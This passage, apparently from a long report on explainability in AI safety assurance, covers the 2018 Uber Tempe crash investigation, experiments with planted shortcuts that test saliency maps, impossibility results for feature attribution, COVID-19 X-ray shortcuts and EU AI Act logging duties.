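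Developers could look for such mismatches while the car is driving. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) examines this kind of monitor and notes that the trace is hard to compare with the path, because the trace describes actions relative to the scene, as in "yield to the cyclist", while the path is a list of coordinates. Software has to locate the cyclist before it can tell whether the car is yielding. Training could also reduce the mismatches. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) finds a tension between the quality of a model's reasoning and its driving performance when developers train it further by trial and error, and proposes a training objective that rewards consistency between the two. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving, so some newer designs keep the reasoning in the network's internal states,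 where nobody can read it.

### Objections to the rubric

Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for NVIDIA, awarded all the marks themselves. They say that the rubric does not depend on any NVIDIA product, and that judging types of output rather than the quality of particular tools left less room for opinion. They also show that raising or lowering any single mark by one step would not change any of the three verdicts, with gaps of at least 50% for hazard identification, 37.5% for incident investigation and 33% for data management.

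A two-point gain for the best non-causal method could overturn two of the verdicts, because the gap would fall to 25% for incident investigation and 17% for data management, both below the threshold. Outside raters could easily disagree by that much, since the team considers five of the criteria at the three decisive stages to be its own interpretation of the clauses. The team plans to have two or three external raters score the whole table without seeing the original scores, and has committed to downgrading any verdict they contest.

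The meaning of "causal" is a more serious problem. Priyadershi and colleagues interpret the standards' requirements for causal evidence in terms of Pearl's interventions and counterfactuals. They acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. ISO/PAS 8800 gives their reading some support, since it lists causal Bayesian networks and counterfactual analysis among its techniques. But safety engineers described causes and effects long before Pearl's work. Skoglund and colleagues identify fault-tree analysis as a technique that engineers can reuse for AI. It works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could produce it. A fault tree has directed links, and if engineers backed each link with a controlled test, the result would arguably meet H1 without a structural causal model. The rubric compares only explanation methods, so it cannot show that a causal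 one is necessary when ordinary safety analysis might be enough.

The label "hazard identification" may also be misleading. ISO/PAS 8800 excludes the hazard analysis of the vehicle, and H3 comes from a clause about analysing the AI system. Engineers normally identify a vehicle's hazards before they have trained a model, so there is nothing yet for an explanation method to explain. The 62.5% gap probably applies more to the later analysis of a trained model than to the start of the lifecycle.

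A causal graph passes H1 even if its arrows are wrong. Priyadershi and colleagues fully accept this, and regard checking the contents of a causal explanation as the main unsolved problem. They add that an inadmissible method can still be useful as supporting evidence, and may work better in practice than a badly fitted causal model.

An assessor can do some of that checking with the pilot's own method. For each arrow from a condition to the planned path, a tester can add the condition to clean clips and see whether the path changes. The same test should cover every condition that has no arrow, such as rain in the pilot, because a graph doesn't show which arrows are missing. The steps between the condition and the path are harder to check. To confirm that fog changes the path by hiding the lead vehicle, a tester would have to restore the vehicle in the foggy images without removing the fog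 and see whether the original path returns.

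## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: tracing a decision through recorded data

Investigators reconstructed a fatal crash of an automated car almost second by second without SHAP, a causal model or a reasoning trace. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 under the control of ATG's own driving system, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency, investigates such accidents to find their causes and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* covers the software.

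### From first detection to impact

The car's radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected objects, and the driving software labelled each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". Most labels came with a likely goal, which for a vehicle in a traffic lane was normally to continue along that lane. The software predicted the object's path from this goal and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. The car reacted if that path crossed its own.

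| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Car and operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the woman |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | Lidar detects her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | |
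| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Delay ends; alert sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

Whenever the label changed, the software treated the woman as a new object and discarded her tracking history, including the earlier positions that would have shown she was crossing the road. When a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a vehicle or cyclist usually would.

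ATG's design also did not account for jaywalking. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing path from the person's movement if it kept the label "pedestrian", but it never gave the woman that label.

The system counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then delayed braking for one second, which ATG called "action suppression", while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. ATG told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause needlessly violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake to its limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

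The published figures allow a rough estimate of what these rules cost. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Suppose it had braked at once, with the deceleration growing at a rate *j*. Until the braking reached its ceiling, the speed after *t* seconds would have been

$$v(t) = v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,j\,t^2$$

With *j* at ATG's limit of 5 m/s³, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. ATG later raised the limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. By the same arithmetic, if the software had predicted her path correctly 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped about six metres short of her without exceeding its original limits. The braking rules made the crash worse, but most of the chance to avoid it was lost earlier, when the software mispredicted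 her path.

### Logs, design information and interviews

| Finding | Main evidence | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| Changing labels and predicted paths | Summary and playback of the system's data, supplied by ATG | None described |
| Speed of the car | The same data | Volvo's own recording modules agreed |
| Loss of tracking history, braking limits, one-second delay | Information about ATG's design | Fits the recorded sequence |
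| Operator looking down | Inward-facing video | Records from a video-streaming service |
| Operator not using the tablet | The tablet's log | Contradicts her interview |
| Jaywalkers were a familiar hazard | Interviews with operators | ATG's training programme |
| A driver could have seen the woman | Night-time test at the site | Analysis of sight lines |

The logs were most useful where someone's recollection was wrong or incomplete. The operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported events to ATG. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. The streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. NTSB counted her glances on the video and found she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds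 before impact and back at the road about one second before. NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond.

Interviews supplied what no log contained, such as the supervisors' admission that they rarely reviewed the inward-facing video.

For an assessor, the labels are the weakest evidence in the table. They came from the company under investigation, and Volvo's modules could confirm the car's speed but not how ATG's software had classified the woman. The NTSB lists three members of the group that examined the automation: its own investigator, ATG's chief of staff and a Volvo director. Nothing suggests that ATG altered the data, which reflected badly on the company. But in a more disputed case, an investigator would want to extract the logs independently.

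The NTSB describes the software without mentioning any explanation method. Investigators could follow the sequence without one because engineers had written the rules for predicting an object's path from its label and for braking based on that path. Those rules supply much of the cause-and-effect chain called for in Priyadershi and colleagues' criteria for incident investigation.

### Why did the software choose those labels?

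The recorded data show what the system did, but not why its perception software labelled a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, then as something unknown, then as a bicycle.

The NTSB makes two remarks about why the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and they do not quite agree. The first is that she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. But according to the report's own description of the design, crosswalks affected the goal assigned to a pedestrian, and the software could label people as pedestrians away from crosswalks. The second is that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system, which is true but would apply equally to any other labelling mistake.

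The bicycle may also have changed the outline that the lidar measured, or the training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles. Investigators cannot tell from a log of labels which of these reasons applies, because each would produce the same entries.

An investigator could test some of these explanations by replaying the recorded sensor data through the same version of the software with one thing changed. Adding a crosswalk to the car's digital map would test the NTSB's first remark. Deleting the bicycle's lidar points would test whether its shape caused the errors, although the gap left in the data might cause errors too. Feature attribution could help the investigator choose which points to delete first, but the replay would provide stronger evidence because it is an intervention.

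ATG did replay the sensor data from the crash, but through its newer September 2018 software. That version labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it. It kept the tracking history when a label changed, allowed for jaywalking and included other changes. The replay suggests that the new software would have avoided the crash, but it does not show which change made the difference or why the old version got the labels wrong.

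Preventing a repeat may not depend much on knowing what caused the wrong label, because a path predictor that keeps a record of an object's past positions can cope with a wrong label whatever its cause. But an assessor of the next version would still want to know the cause, because the same weakness might make the software fail to detect someone at all, and the predictor would then have no past positions to use.

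### The missing requirements

ATG knew about jaywalkers, but its software design did not account for them. It trained operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers, and operators said they encountered them routinely. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The hazard could be traced to operator training but not to a requirement on path prediction. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, PBL, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list, argues that a hazard identification process would surely have exposed the unsuitable object categories.

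Two requirements would have covered most of the sequence. The first might read, for example, "the system shall predict a crossing path for a person moving across the road, with or without a crosswalk". The second might read "a change of label shall not erase an object's recorded positions". An engineer could have tested both in simulation before the car drove on a public road.

ATG had removed other safeguards. It switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. ATG had also cut the number of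 operators per car from two to one in autumn 2017, about five months before the crash.

The safety argument therefore relied heavily on the claim that one person would stay alert and take over in time. Nobody at ATG was responsible for challenging that claim. The company had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations covered the safety manager's role but lacked experience in safety management. The NTSB notes that research consistently finds people very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse as the automation becomes more reliable.

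NTSB gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It lists ATG's risk assessment, oversight of operators and handling of complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green finds this choice of probable cause inexplicable because the same report recognises that vigilance fades over many uneventful trips. Both sides accept the same sequence of events but disagree over which part of it to call the cause, so more data would not settle the disagreement. NTSB did address the organisation in its recommendation to ATG, which was to finish setting up a safety management system. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* records that another developer has since acquired ATG and that the recommendation was closed in April 2024.

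### What an investigator needs preserved

The Tempe investigation relied on five kinds of record:

- Inputs. The raw sensor data made the replay possible. A log that kept only the labels would not have.
- The exact version of the software, including the trained weights, maps and settings. A typed version number is a fragile link. The technical report gives it as 2018.071.3p1, with a final digit, while the final report prints a letter "l" there. A digital fingerprint computed from the files would avoid this.
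- Intermediate outputs, meaning the labels, tracked positions and predicted paths. NTSB's table gives only the winning label. A score for every label would show whether "pedestrian" had been a close second or nowhere near.
- Thresholds and timing rules. Without the braking limits and the one-second delay, the car's failure to brake would look like a fault in the brakes or the detector.
- Handovers between the system and the person, including alerts, button presses and steering. In Tempe these showed that the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

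### The same crash with an end-to-end model

The Tempe crash was comparatively easy to reconstruct because engineers had divided the system into stages and recorded what passed between them. An end-to-end driving model uses a single network that learns to turn camera images into a planned path, and it doesn't have to label anything in between.

If such a model had been driving in Tempe, its log might have held only the images and a planned path that continued straight ahead. An investigator could not tell from these whether the model had failed to detect the woman, had predicted that she would stop, or had detected her crossing and still planned no braking. Developers would need to fix each fault differently. The first might require more varied training images, and the third might require a change to the training objective.

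Developers can also train the model to draw boxes around people, but a correct box, like the written reasons of Alpamayo and AutoVLA, may have little effect on the path.

Replay therefore becomes more important. With the weights and the original images, an investigator can recompute the network's internal activity after the crash, even if the car never stored it. The investigator can also edit the woman out of the images and run the model again. If the path stays the same, the model was probably not responding to her. If it changes, she had some influence, and further edits to her position or direction might show how the model predicted she would move. Some models choose their outputs partly at random, so the log would also have to include the random seed, the number needed to repeat those choices.

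### Logging, information and oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require some of these records for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), an amending law, postponed the relevant duties in Articles 12 to 14. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

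The Act leaves vehicle approval largely to separate EU laws, so these articles will probably affect self-driving cars only indirectly, through vehicle rules that take them into account. The Omnibus contains a provision of this kind for aviation.

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the input data that produced a match. For other systems, it does not specify whether to keep raw inputs, intermediate outputs or the model version. An engineering guide to the Act, *Record Keeping*, suggests logging inputs, outputs, timestamps and changes by users. Those logs would include some of the data needed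 to trace the Tempe crash, but not the system's internal labels and predicted paths.

*Obligations on providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the minimum retention period for logs as six months. That is long enough after a crash, because investigators can secure the data at once. It may be too short for harm that people notice slowly, such as when a medical model keeps patients on ventilators longer than necessary.

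Article 13 requires that deployers, the organisations that use a system, be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately, according to *Article 13* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. The instructions must cover accuracy, foreseeable risks and how to collect and interpret the logs. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A provider can use explanation methods to meet this duty, as *Transparency and Provision of Information* notes, but the article does not name a method or require anyone to show that an explanation is faithful.

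Under *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. *Human Oversight* interprets this to mean that overseers can monitor the system for anomalies, understand its outputs and avoid relying on it too much. ATG's arrangement would have made all three difficult. The system gave no sign that it kept relabelling the woman, and it sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator was alone and had to stay attentive on a route she had already completed 73 times.

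## Experiments with planted faults: whether explanations reveal a defective model

The Tempe investigators could not establish why the software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian, so nobody could have checked an explanation of that error against the truth. Researchers who evaluate explanation methods avoid this problem by planting a fault. For example, they paste a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray from one group of patients, so that the model learns to recognise the tag instead of the anatomy. They confirm the fault by adding the tag to other X-rays and checking whether the prediction changes. Then they test whether an explanation method exposes the fault. They also apply the method to a model without the fault, because a method that flagged every model as faulty would be useless.

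### Scrambling the network

The simplest defective model is one that has learned nothing useful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used such models in two tests. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output to the input, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a widely used image classifier. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so this network could only guess the labels of new pictures. A map that reflects what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

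Randomising the network's layers changed the maps from Grad-CAM and from the plain gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the test because its maps looked the same however many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together, also failed.

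Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The method adds up the gradients along a path from a blank reference image to the real one, then multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative scores were no longer related to the original ones. The outline remained because the multiplication leaves the picture visible whatever the weights are. DeepLIFT, the method in the ventilator safety case, approximates a similar product, so an assessor of that model could reasonably ask for the weight test.

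Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Its output looked very similar to some of the saliency maps. A saliency map of a chest X-ray could therefore trace the ribs and heart convincingly and still reveal nothing about the network.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of the weight test depend on the task, so a failure may not show a flaw in the method. In a picture with one central object, maps of a trained and a random network may both highlight that object. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these pictures. It highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

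A pass also doesn't prove that a map describes the network correctly, only that the map depends on it. A program that used the weights only to seed a random pattern would pass too. Researchers still use the test on new models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed considerably when the weights did, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", which is a stronger conclusion than the test supports.

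### A hospital tag in the corner of an X-ray

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted a more realistic fault. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise ten breeds of dog. In each task they gave one class a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. Among the hand X-rays, for example, only those in the pre-puberty class had the tag.

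To confirm that a network relied on the tag, the team computed

$$\text{score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with tag}) = \text{pre-puberty} \;\big|\; f(x) \neq \text{pre-puberty}\bigr)$$

The score is the share of other X-rays that the network moves into the pre-puberty class once someone adds the tag. The team counted a network as defective if the score was above 0.85, and as healthy if it was below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

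They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, where scores of 0.2 to 0.4 are weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives average results for the hand X-rays. In it, "three methods" means the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Maps compared | Tag, three methods | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, three methods | Blur, guided backpropagation |
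|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective network on an image with the shortcut, against an ideal map of the shortcut alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Defective against healthy network, on images without the shortcut | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Defective against healthy network, on images with the shortcut | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the tester supplied an image containing it. But the healthy network's maps also resembled the ideal map of the tag, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network ignored the tag. Guided backpropagation scored best on the defective network but also came closest to a false alarm on the healthy one. This fits its failure in the earlier weight test, since the method may highlight the tag's sharp edges whether or not the network uses them.

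The maps did poorly on the blurred background. But another table in the paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison, so the numbers for blur are uncertain. The conclusion may still be right, since the paper cites earlier work by Zhou and colleagues where attribution methods also failed on signals that people cannot easily see.

The comparison on images without the shortcut matters most for an assessor, who normally doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault in this case. Their figures support this for guided backpropagation, whose maps of the two networks were nearly the same, but the other methods' maps were only weakly similar. Maps of two healthy networks trained from different random starting weights might differ just as much, but the study did not measure this. *Explainer Divergence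 Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of defective and healthy models, using a score that applies to every type of explanation, and concludes that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But an assessor with a single model has no healthy version to compare it with.

The team also tested two methods that do not produce saliency maps:

- TCAV is a concept-based method, so the tester chooses which concept to score and supplies images that show it. It detected the tag and the stripes when the team tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but not the blur. Scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist bones, gave no sign that anything was wrong.
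- With influence functions, which the ventilator team also used, more of the top-ranked training images had a tag if the test image had one. But one common quality check, the share of top-ranked images from the correct class, improved in the defective networks. A developer who relied on that check would have become more confident in a worse model.

Both methods worked only when the tester already suspected the tag. Similarly, among 200 participants who judged a dog-breed model with or without explanations, only those who knew about possible shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the defective version.

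Software can cut images into segments and treat each segment as a candidate concept, so that nobody has to guess the concept. Adebayo and colleagues found that this method isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples they tried and did not work for stripes or blur.

### Opposite behaviour with the same attribution

These failures could be faults of particular programs that better ones would fix. For feature attribution, some of the difficulty is mathematical, and a model with one input is enough to show it. Let the reference value of the input be 0 and its actual value 1, and compare two models:

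$$f(t) = t \qquad\qquad g(t) = 3t - 2t^2$$

The models *f* and *g* both output 0 at the reference input and 1 at the actual input. SHAP and integrated gradients divide the whole difference between these outputs among the inputs. These models have only one input, so it receives an attribution of 1 in both. But if the input rises from 1 to 1.1, *f* rises to 1.1 while *g* falls to 0.88. An engineer who took the positive attribution to mean that a larger input gives a larger output would be wrong about *g*.

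Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. It covers every attribution method with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. The method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output on the reference data:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

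A feature attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around its actual value, and some of the reference data must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the family of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

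Suppose a user has only the attributions and wants to decide between two descriptions of the model near the case, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output falls". Sensitivity is the chance of a correct answer when the second description is true, and specificity the chance when the first is true, each taken for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

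A coin toss achieves 1, with a half for each. The proof builds one model for each description, then changes how both models behave far from the case until their attributions match. The changes don't reach the neighbourhood of the case, so the models still differ there as much as before.

The result concerns the worst case, so it might not apply to a network trained on real data. To check, the team trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising an input would increase the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

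The finding has exceptions, since all the methods work for a model that is a plain weighted sum, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. But it weakens any safety case that cites a near-zero SHAP value as proof that a model ignores an input.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of changing the input and running the model. If the output can change only gradually, they can calculate how many runs would be enough. In their example, a tester wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms. By the same formula, a single input would need only five runs. The number of runs needed therefore grows very quickly with the number of inputs that change together, and a tester still has to decide which ones to change.

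### When two methods disagree

In the one-input example, the gradient of *g* at the actual value is −1, while SHAP gives +1. Both are correct, because the gradient describes the effect of a small change from the input's current value, while SHAP describes the effect of the entire change from the reference to that value. A safety engineer who saw only the two scores might conclude that one of the programs was broken.

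Conflicts between explanation methods are common. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered them in their daily work. The paper also calls for principled measures to identify the reliable explanation when methods conflict.

According to *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), a model's decision generally has no single "true internal reason". The paper shows several counterfactual programs giving different explanations for the same loan applicant. It warns that this allows manipulation, since a developer could run several methods and submit the most reassuring result. An assessor could make this harder by having the developer name the method, its settings and the test cases before anyone runs it.

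*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. That would reduce some confusion for an assessor, but agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because two methods that miss the same thing will also agree. SHAP and integrated gradients agree perfectly about *g*, and both would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens if the input rises.

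Correlated inputs cause a further problem that better methods cannot remove. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order) at once. Suppose two ventilator settings, PEEP and the oxygen fraction, nearly always change together. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on PEEP, and another an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the oxygen fraction. A faithful ranking has to put a different setting first for each network, so it is not stable. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the networks, and a ranking that declares a tie is incomplete. The proof checker Lean has verified the core argument.

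A feature ranking in a safety case may therefore go out of date whenever the developer retrains the model. A changed ranking does not necessarily indicate a fault, because the new model may rely on the other of two interchangeable inputs.

### What the COVID-19 classifiers had learned

Explanations have nonetheless helped expose real faults. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this type in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and found that most of the networks' performance came from shortcuts.

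The training data made this likely. Like the earlier groups, they took the positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 COVID-19 images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the letter marking the patient's left or right side, would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

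The first warning came when the networks lost half their predictive performance in an ordinary test on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia. Using simpler networks didn't help, nor did using stricter labels that counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Networks trained on the Valencia images and tested on the original ones also did badly, although the Valencia data came from one region and looked better matched.

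Saliency maps then suggested what the shortcuts were. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the left-right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm. The team also trained a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to edit images, to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added or removed markers and altered the image borders.

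Finally, the team edited X-rays by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their previous value for the positive one. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. None of these swaps lowered the odds for the positive image as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative image as much. In another test, moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the odds by about 700.

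The swaps are the strongest part of the evidence. The maps came from Expected Gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images, so the impossibility theorem covers it. DeGrave and colleagues justify the choice partly by a guarantee that such methods give no importance to unimportant pixels, but a pixel with a score of zero can still affect the output. The maps helped the team choose what to swap, and the swaps showed that the network responded to the swapped features.

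The team also already knew that the positive and negative images came from different places, that performance had fallen, and which regions radiologists examine for COVID-19. Without that medical knowledge, a highlighted diaphragm would not have looked suspicious.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because testing at new hospitals can miss shortcuts that work there too. For example, patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both datasets. This is a good argument for looking beyond accuracy, but it doesn't show that an explanation method would find a shortcut that nobody recognised as one.

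Later tools search the data for shortcuts before anyone relies on the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors built for particular shortcuts. They found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a popular public dataset, but none in three datasets assembled by medical professionals. Those three datasets could still contain shortcuts that the detectors were not built to find. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a broader tool that summarises large collections of X-rays and selects a subset for people to inspect.

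### Searching inside the network

An assessor who does not know what to look for needs a way to list what a network has learned. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, offer one of the stronger recent attempts. SemanticLens works on the individual neurons of an image network in three steps:

1. For each neuron, it collects the image patches that activate the neuron most strongly, typically about 30.
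2. It passes these patches through a second model, such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space. The average of the results becomes the neuron's position in that space.
3. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to a given prediction.

An assessor can then type "watermark" and get the neurons whose patches lie closest to that word. To audit a class, the assessor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts, and SemanticLens measures how closely each important neuron matches either list. A person inspects the neurons that match neither.

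Dreyer and colleagues audited how an image-recognition network identifies oxen. It had neurons for curved horns and rough fur, but also for carts, palm trees and Indian people, all common beside oxen in the training photographs. In artificial images without an ox, any one of these features alone had little effect, but when a person pulled a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among the network's top five answers more than half the time. The network also used some spurious or background concept for each of the 26 other classes they audited.

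The main advance over TCAV is that the assessor can also inspect neurons that match no predefined concept. In the ox example, these neurons revealed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people without anyone having to name these concepts first. The assessor still has to look at the patches and recognise what they have in common, which is easy for palm trees but would probably be harder for a slight blur.

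A test on skin cancer was less encouraging. The network distinguished melanoma from other skin conditions. Dreyer and colleagues based the valid concepts on a checklist that dermatologists use, and took the spurious ones, including rulers, sticking plasters and reddened skin, from earlier studies that had reported these problems. SemanticLens found neurons for all three, and the network used them. The team then switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the relevant layer. Accuracy on melanoma images without such artefacts rose slightly, from 71.4% to at most 72.8% across the fixes they tried. But adding a red tint to images of other conditions still cut accuracy by more than 20%. Only retraining with artefacts pasted at random onto the training images made the network much less sensitive to them.

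The search had therefore found a real fault but missed some of the neurons involved. A developer who switched off the suspicious neurons, repeated the search and found nothing might have concluded that the problem was solved. The red tint, which requires no explanation method, showed that the fault remained.

SemanticLens also depends on how well a network separates concepts into different neurons. Some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and Dreyer and colleagues found this more often in vision transformers than in the older networks they examined. In their main experiments, they looked for faults that networks had learned from ordinary data, so the results do not measure what share of faults the method would miss.

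### What a clean result is worth

A tester can confirm a suspected fault directly, but has no equivalent check for a clean result. If a map highlights the hospital tag, that alone is weak evidence of a fault, because maps of healthy networks highlighted the tag too. But the tester can add the tag to other X-rays and count how many predictions change. If predictions change, the fault is real even if the explanation method is generally unreliable, and one such fault can be enough to defeat a claim in the safety case.

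A method may find nothing because the model is sound, or because the tester did not use an image containing the shortcut or did not think of the right concept. The method may also be insensitive to the network, or the fault may be of a kind, such as blur, that does not stand out in a map.

The value of a clean result depends on how often the method detects existing faults. Suppose one in five candidate models has a serious shortcut, and the tester checks every suspected shortcut and rules out all false alarms. If the method finds 30% of shortcuts, a clean result lowers the chance of a serious shortcut only from 20% to about 15%. If it finds 95%, the chance falls to about 1%.

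Developers could estimate this rate by planting faults in copies of their own model and giving the copies to testers who don't know what the faults are. If the testers found all of 20 independently chosen faults, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that they would find at least 86% of similar ones. This claim is limited to similar faults, so success with tags would not show that the testers could find a blurred background.

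## Medical AI in the United Kingdom: explanations for regulators, clinicians and patients

Hospital doctors and patients have to judge whatever explanation comes with a product, and cannot test the explanation method by planting faults in the model. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, has used the AI Airlock to try to establish what each group needs from an explanation. In this programme, companies test real products with the regulator to find out where the rules are unclear.

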